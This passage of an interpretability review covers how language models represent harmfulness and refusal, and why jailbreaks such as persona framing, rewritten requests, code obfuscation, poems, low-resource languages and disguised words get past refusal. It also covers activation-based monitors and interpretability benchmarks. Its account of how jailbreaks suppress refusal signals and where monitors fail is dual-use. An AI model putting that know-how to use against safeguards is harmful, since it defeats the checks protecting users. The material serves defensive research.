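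Researchers disagree about whether all refusal passes through the shared signal. Joad and colleagues describe different refusal directions as combinations of a common set of features. Wollschläger and colleagues report directions that affect refusal without affecting one another, which would require at least some separate routes. The claim that a single direction accounts for all refusal is hard to defend, because some directions remove little of it and the kinds of refusal differ so much. Whether models have separate refusal mechanisms in normal use is less certain, because the evidence depends on directions that researchers optimised to change refusal.

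Wollschläger and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, as did Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, so researchers could test directly whether the independent directions share a route to the output. They could steer along each direction while blocking the 8,000 edges that carry the effect of the ordinary refusal direction. If any direction still changed refusal, it would have a route of its own; otherwise, the directions would share one.

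## Does a jailbroken model recognise the harmful request?

A jailbroken model may fail to represent a request as harmful, or it may represent the harm and comply anyway. Researchers have found both failures, in one case within a single reply.

### Reading harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The chat format adds a few tokens between the user's instruction and the model's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. They had noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often without the added tokens, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

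At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They could then score any other activation $h$ by which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

The model's mistakes are informative because they separate harmfulness from refusal. When the model answered a harmful request, its internal representation at the end of the instruction still resembled those of other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt it resembled those of other requests the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and other refused requests at the end of the prompt. Of the neighbouring tokens that Zhao and colleagues checked, only the last token of the instruction tracked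 harmfulness in all their models.

The difference in means gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. However, adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different things. The pattern at the end of the prompt could also arise because the model misjudges the harmfulness of the requests it handles wrongly.

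Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". The models normally answer "No" for a harmless request, such as one about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

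This is good evidence that the directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because adding that direction to a harmful request also produced "No". The direction seems to promote words like "No", which would hide a change in judgement whenever the answer was already "No". In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a co-author accepted that the direction may work superficially, by eliciting refusal words. Neutral answer options, such as A and B, would avoid this problem.

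A later attempt to repeat the steering test had mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result did not hold up in a second test, which used vectors of matched length and a random direction as a control. In that test, steering along the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies and pushed them toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

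### What information does refusal use?

Reblitz-Richardson also tested how much of a model's moral judgement its refusals depend on. The main experiment patched activations in OLMo-3-7B between 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. Each patch covered only the top $k$ directions of a subspace computed from texts with moral content. The table gives the share of the full patch's effect that these restricted patches reproduced:

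| Directions patched ($k$) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement but not on refusal. Patching a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow harm signal rather than on most of the moral content the model represents. If so, a jailbreak would only have to disrupt that signal, and the model could still judge the request correctly.

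The evidence for this is limited. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the overall gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. The patches were scored by how far they moved internal directions, not by whether the model refused. In a related test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests.

Judging and refusing are less separate in Llama-3.1-8B than in OLMo. In Llama, patching the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while patching the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60 but hardly changed OLMo's.

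### Different jailbreaks cause different failures

When Zhao and colleagues applied their scores to jailbreak prompts, the refusal score was negative overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. Those jailbreaks seem to suppress refusal without hiding the harm from the model.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reported that successful jailbreaks lowered activation along a harmfulness direction in most of the models it tested. It checked this direction by showing that adding it to the model's activations caused refusals. Adding a refusal direction would also cause refusals, so the measured drop may partly be a drop in refusal. The jailbreaks that lowered harmfulness most were also not the most successful, so something else must contribute to jailbreaks' success.

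Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of jailbreaks. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B for successful jailbreaks of three types. They also computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies, to see whether the signals returned while it was writing. At layer 27, the results were:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Signals during the reply |
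|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed | Both high |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | High | Both high |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

Persona framing is the clearest case of a model complying even though it represents the harm. When the request was rewritten, the model did not represent the harm until it was writing the answer. Chua and colleagues argue that by then the prompt has already committed the model to complying.

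The model complied with the rewritten requests even though they activated the refusal direction, so a high value along this direction at layer 27 is evidently not enough to produce a refusal. The signals during the reply may look stronger than they are, because the researchers measured each type of jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked. A direction that separates harmful replies from harmless ones may also respond to the subject of the text as well as to its harmfulness.

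In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) compared requests that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B refused with successful jailbreak versions of the same requests. Under a jailbreak, some attention heads in early layers contributed much less to the refusal direction, mainly because of the tokens the jailbreak added. Other heads, in the middle layers, stayed active or became more active.

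Suppressing only eight of the early heads was enough to raise compliance with normally refused requests from 0% to over 95%, though real jailbreaks may also work in other ways. The sample was selective, since only 378 and 176 of roughly 10,000 jailbreak attempts met the criteria for inclusion.

The signal that persisted in the middle layers lies along a direction that Yin and colleagues call the refusal direction, but it may largely represent harmfulness. They took this direction from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, and in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar at around that layer. If the signal mostly represents harmfulness, its persistence need not contradict the finding that jailbreaks suppress refusal.

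### A word the model did not represent until it wrote it

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to recognise a disguised request for weapon-making instructions, which it began to answer before declining. The dangerous word was not in the prompt, so the model had to assemble it from letters.

When a user makes the same request openly, features for the word combine with features for making something to activate features for that specific request. These lead to a refusal through general harm features, as in the bleach and ammonia example. In the graph for the disguised request, separate groups of features each promoted some of the letters directly in the output. The model never combined the letters into a representation of the word, so it wrote the word before it could recognise the request as harmful.

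After that, the model could read the word in its own reply, but it still did not refuse. The graphs for the next few tokens showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path toward a refusal. Attribution graphs include only active features, so they could not show why the refusal features stayed inactive. The researchers therefore inspected the activations directly and found two features that plausibly represent harmful requests. Here, these features reached only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activation on the open request.

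The researchers suspected that the model had represented the subject but had not connected it with the user's request for instructions. Features representing the subject and the request together became active only when the model restated the request in its reply. To test this explanation, the researchers activated one of these combined features on the disguised word, at ten times the strength it later reached on its own. The features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the word in general did not make refusal the most likely response at any strength they tried, and raised its probability to at most 6%.

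The contrast supports this explanation, although ten times the natural activation is a very strong intervention. The intervention also produced a refusal only when attention was allowed to change, which suggests that part of the missing step takes place in attention.

Once the model had restated the request, the combined features reached about 80% of their activation on the open request. The model had earlier failed to recognise what the user wanted, but it now represented this and still usually failed to act on it. The probability of switching to a refusal was only about 5% immediately after the restatement. Later in the sentence, grammar and consistency with the words already written made a refusal unlikely.

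The refusal came at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, features for a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests to promote the word "However". An intervention confirmed only part of this account. With the new-sentence features set to zero and attention frozen, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When attention was free to change, the model kept complying. The new-sentence features matter for the refusal, but their main effect seems to come through changes in attention, which the graph does not trace.

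All of this comes from one prompt. Slight changes to its wording made the model very likely to refuse right after restating the request. Other jailbreaks that disguise a word may succeed or fail for different reasons.

### Poems and less common languages

Rewriting a harmful request as a poem makes a model less likely to refuse it, without hiding any single word in this way. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B about 1,200 harmful requests in prose and the same number in verse. The model gave unsafe replies to 10% of the prose requests and 47% of the poems. In smaller tests, no single poetic device accounted for the difference.

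The researchers then trained probes on the model's attention patterns rather than the residual stream. For each prompt, they recorded attention during the first 50 tokens of the reply and summarised it in 72 numbers. A linear probe distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Separate probes for predicting whether a reply would be unsafe were only 67% accurate for prose and 66% for poems, while guessing would be right a little over 50% of the time.

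Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the poetic form but processes it largely independently of detecting harm. Their evidence supports the claim about recognising poetic form well, but not the claim that this processing is largely independent of detecting harm. Every request was harmful and the probes predicted the model's behaviour, so the experiment did not measure whether the model detected the harm.

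The low accuracy may also be due to summarising the activations as 72 numbers. After 50 tokens, a model has usually begun either to refuse or to comply, and its full activations must differ between the two cases, but the 72 numbers apparently lose much of that difference. A better test would be to train a probe for harmfulness on the residual stream, using both harmful and harmless poems.

Translation can cause either failure, depending on the language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models on 385 harmful requests and matching harmless ones in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of available training data. Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse about 8% of the translated harmful requests in the tier with the most data, and over 70% in the two with the least.

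For the first three language tiers, linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85, even in languages where the models often complied with harmful requests. In the lowest tier, the AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in the late layers. The models may not represent the harm in these languages, or they may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

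A probe can detect harm with a high AUC even when the model does not represent that harm in a form that can trigger refusal. Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, so a probe for Turkish can use a direction that the refusal mechanism does not respond to. The probe directions for other languages were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones in the top tier and nearly perpendicular to them in the lowest. The researchers classed most failures as mixed, meaning that the harm and refusal signals were both weak. They found no case in which the harm signal was fully intact and only refusal was suppressed.

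These results are correlational because the researchers did not patch or steer the models. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal more strongly than harmfulness. They counted every coherent reply that was not a refusal as a successful jailbreak, but in a language that a model barely knows, it may have misunderstood some of the requests.

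### Where should a monitor look?

If a model represents a request as harmful but complies anyway, a monitor should read the model's representation of harmfulness instead of its representation of refusal. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a monitor that does this by classifying requests from the model's activations at the end of the instruction. For Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

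Such a monitor may keep working even if someone removes a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed how they represented harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, also detected harmful intent from the residual streams of 12 fairly small models, with a mean AUROC of 0.982. Some of these models had had their refusals removed.

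A monitor can instead try to detect the jailbreak itself. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a simple classifier on internal representations to distinguish jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. Like the harm probes that learned phrasing, such a monitor may learn only the style of the prompt. For example, if it is trained on harmful poems and harmless prose, it could flag every poem.

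If the model does not recognise the harmful request in the prompt, a monitor that reads only the prompt has little to detect. The monitor would also have to check the reply, because the harm signal returned there for rewritten requests and Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the disguised request only in its reply. Since a model may write some harmful text before the signal appears, the system should hold back text until the monitor has checked it. For languages in which the harm signal is absent, translating the request into English before checking it may work better than lowering the monitor's threshold.

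Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions, in the prompt and during the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 43% to 9%. It also lowered refusals of harmless requests on one test from 11% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the jailbreak success rate to 16%, but raised those refusals to 24%.

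The training helped much more against rewritten requests, where attack success fell from 47% to 6%, than against code obfuscation, where it fell only from 35% to 29%. The researchers explain that their training strengthens a harm signal the model already has, and code obfuscation leaves little of that signal to strengthen. They did not test attackers who know about the defence and design their prompts to avoid both directions.

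## How have the methods been tested against each other?

Most studies of planning, hallucination and refusal apply one or two methods to models and prompts that the researchers chose themselves. When two studies disagree, the cause may be the method, the model or the prompts. Benchmarks reduce this uncertainty by running many methods on the same models and examples.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

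*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods detect whether a text expresses a concept and how well they get a model to write about that concept. The concepts came in sets of 500 from the labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, language models generated 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognise the word.

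To measure steering, a language model judge rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the user's instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing the concept into a reply that ignores the question. The averages over both models were:

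| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A method that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well. The linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. This gap is consistent with logistic regression giving weight to entries that only help to cancel noise. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept in the training examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

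The detection scores are also less impressive than they look. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so much of this task can be solved from vocabulary.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs because their features had poor labels. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature got a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. On several of the sites they used, steering with the 50 best matches scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

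This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but the test was easier than Wu and colleagues'. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature, whereas Wu and colleagues measured how well a method handles a given concept. A well-matched feature may not exist for the particular concept someone needs to steer.

### Finding circuits and variables

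*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested methods for finding mechanisms. One half covers circuits. The tasks are the "Mary and John" names task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

To score a circuit $C$, the researchers replace everything outside it with activations from a different prompt and compute $f(C)$, the same ratio as the $F$ defined for refusal circuits. If the logit differences are 6 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and 0 with every component replaced, then $f$ is 6/4 = 1.5. The circuit performs better than the model, presumably because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Whether that is good depends on the aim, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores:

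$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the model's edges. A high CPR means the circuits perform the task well, and a CMD near zero means they behave like the full model.

EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points, did best overall. When those points lay between the two inputs, its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 depending on the task and model, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. The best methods have some advantage because the evaluation replaces activations in the same way they do when searching for circuits.

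Exact patching of each edge did not always beat the estimates. It had a CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen2.5 0.5B. On a small model trained to contain a known circuit, it identified the right edges with an AUROC of 0.28, worse than guessing, while one version of EAP-IG reached 0.81. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples to save time, which may partly explain these results. Exact patching can also miss interactions between edges, because it measures one edge at a time.

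The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a variable from a proposed algorithm. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by computing a "carry the one" variable, which is 1 because 7 + 5 is more than 9. For 30 + 47, the variable is 0. If the model uses this algorithm, copying only this variable from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 42 to 32. The method's score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

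Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations for which these swaps work, usually did best. In Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 75% across layers for the continent a city is on. Selecting ordinary dimensions of the activation vector gave 66%, selecting SAE features gave 64%, and swapping the whole vector gave 48%. DAS's lead is unsurprising, because it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. SAE features did no better than ordinary dimensions, which is more informative. For the carry variable, DAS averaged 54% in Llama 3.1 8B and 31%, about chance, in Gemma. These models may add numbers in some other way.

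*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries to the same benchmark. One team combined the scores of four circuit-finding methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign when it resampled the training examples, which generally improved CMD. No method had the best score on both CPR and CMD.

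### Comparisons on refusal and planning

Neither AxBench nor MIB tests planning, hallucination or refusal. MIB's questions about cities and science come closest to testing hallucination, but its variable tests discard every example the model answers wrongly, and a study of hallucination would need those examples. The circuit methods in MIB and the shared task do not include attribution graphs built with transcoders. The useful comparisons for these behaviours and graphs come from smaller studies.

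Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared two ways of finding a refusal circuit: a direct search and a search split at the refusal direction. The split search recovered 70% of the refusal signal even with only 2,699 edges, while the direct search recovered 55%. The comparison probably favours the split search, because they created the corrupted run by removing that same refusal direction.

Jacopin compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on rhymes in Llama 3.2 1B. Steering with five per-layer features raised the probability of the target word by 0.986, while steering with five cross-layer features had almost no effect. Jacopin had ranked the cross-layer features only by their output to their own layer. When he ranked them by their best match in any layer they write to, the increase was between 0.87 and 0.92. As with SAEs in AxBench, the method's apparent weakness came largely from how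 the researcher chose features.

### Random features and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake on a BERT model with random weights. Several components of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. About ten of every 200 such tests on pure noise will pass.

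Correcting for the number of tests removes these false findings, but not the above-chance scores that probes reach on random networks. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of random networks.

A natural remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If the trained network scores higher than all $B$ copies, the probability of this happening by chance is

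$$p = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

so 20 copies are enough for $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. Randomising only one block of layers tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned, and shuffled labels serve the same purpose as a control task. These checks set a low bar. A finding that passes them depends on training, but the explanation the researcher gives for it may still be wrong.

Steering experiments also need random features and random directions of the same length as controls. Jacopin ran both controls for the injected rhyme words in three model-transcoder pairs. Most random features, like the real ones, had their largest effect at the last token of the prompt, so the position of the effect is weak evidence about rhyme.

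The size of the effect is more informative. In Gemma 2 2B, the real feature raised its word's probability to 0.48, while no random feature raised the probability of its own top word above 0.000004. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 0.85 and 0.003. In Qwen3-0.6B, they were 0.009 and 0.002, too close to distinguish the real feature from a random one. Jacopin also ran the experiment on versions of Gemma with random or shuffled weights, where the intervention raised the target's probability at most 99-fold, compared with about ten-million-fold in the trained model.

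Before running these controls, Jacopin set a criterion that random interventions should raise the target word's probability less than tenfold. Only Gemma met this criterion. In the other two models, the target was a common word such as "that", and many random interventions raised its tiny starting probability by a factor of 10 to 200. Jacopin then switched to absolute probabilities, which is sensible, and readers can see that the change came after the results because the original criterion was on record.

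The best of many settings may have scored well partly by luck, and testing it on held-out prompts guards against this. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. MIB keeps a hidden test set, and for the names task this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public examples.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

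Different explanations of the same behavior can pass all of these tests equally well. Suppose two attention heads each copy the right name to the output, and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them reproduces the model's answer, whichever one it is. This redundancy also makes self-repair possible.

Even a single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. In a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1, a hidden neuron might compute $a + b$, which is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts the neuron as "on" above 0.5 will conclude that it computes "$a$ or $b$", while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes "$a$ and $b$".

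Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the different explanations that fit a network trained to compute XOR, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. The researchers also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for each in the network. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under interventions, with 159 different matches in total.

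When the network's hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may allow fewer alternative interpretations than these toy networks, but nobody can list all the circuits in a large model to check.

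The counts probably overstate how much the explanations differ, because a circuit and the same circuit with one unnecessary neuron can count as two explanations. Some claims may also hold in every circuit that fits. If all the circuits for the Dallas prompt passed through a representation of Texas, it would not matter much which one a researcher had found. The two algorithms for XOR are a more serious problem because they have different intermediate steps, and an explanation of planning or refusal is supposed to identify those steps.

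Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. An explanation that predicts a model's behaviour and lets people control it can be useful even if others do so equally well. That standard is reasonable for a safety monitor, but not for the claim that a model chose its rhyme in advance. Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little, since many of the alternatives in these experiments were equally simple. More varied interventions are more promising, because two algorithms that produce the same outputs under one set of swaps may produce different outputs under another. Where several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

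### Mappings that are too flexible

To find an algorithm's variable in a network, a researcher needs a mapping from activations to the variable and back. DAS uses a rotation, which can only pick out directions. In the shared task, one team added non-linear functions when training the mapping, and the average score for a city's continent in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues caution that a variable found this way may not be in the model. They cite a 2025 result by Sutter, Minder and colleagues that non-linear mappings are expressive enough to find potentially any feature, including ones the model does not have.

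An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer of a network only stores the numbers 17 and 25, and later layers add them without computing a carry. A very flexible mapping can compute the carry, 1, from the two stored numbers and present it as a variable. When the researcher sets that variable to 0, the algorithm predicts the answer 32. The mapping back to activations can then produce a vector very close to the one for 12 + 20, so the network answers 32. Every swap succeeds, although only the mapping computed a carry. A rotation could not do this, because no direction in a vector that stores two numbers corresponds to the carry between their last digits.

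This is the same problem that low selectivity reveals in probes, and swapping activations does not solve it. Researchers can respond by limiting the mapping, for instance to a rotation and a small number of directions, but they may then miss variables that the model represents non-linearly. Mueller and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the poor results on the carry variable. In the shared task, a simpler mapping without the extra network layer did about as well as the most flexible one, so there was little reason to accept the additional risk that comes with flexibility.

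Another check is to test the mapping on new sums, where it will fail if it has only memorised its training examples. A mapping that has learned to compute carries itself will still succeed, so this test cannot rule out that the mapping, rather than the model, is computing them. Fitting the same mapping to a randomised network is a better check. If the carry can be recovered there too, the score on the trained network is not evidence that the model computes it.
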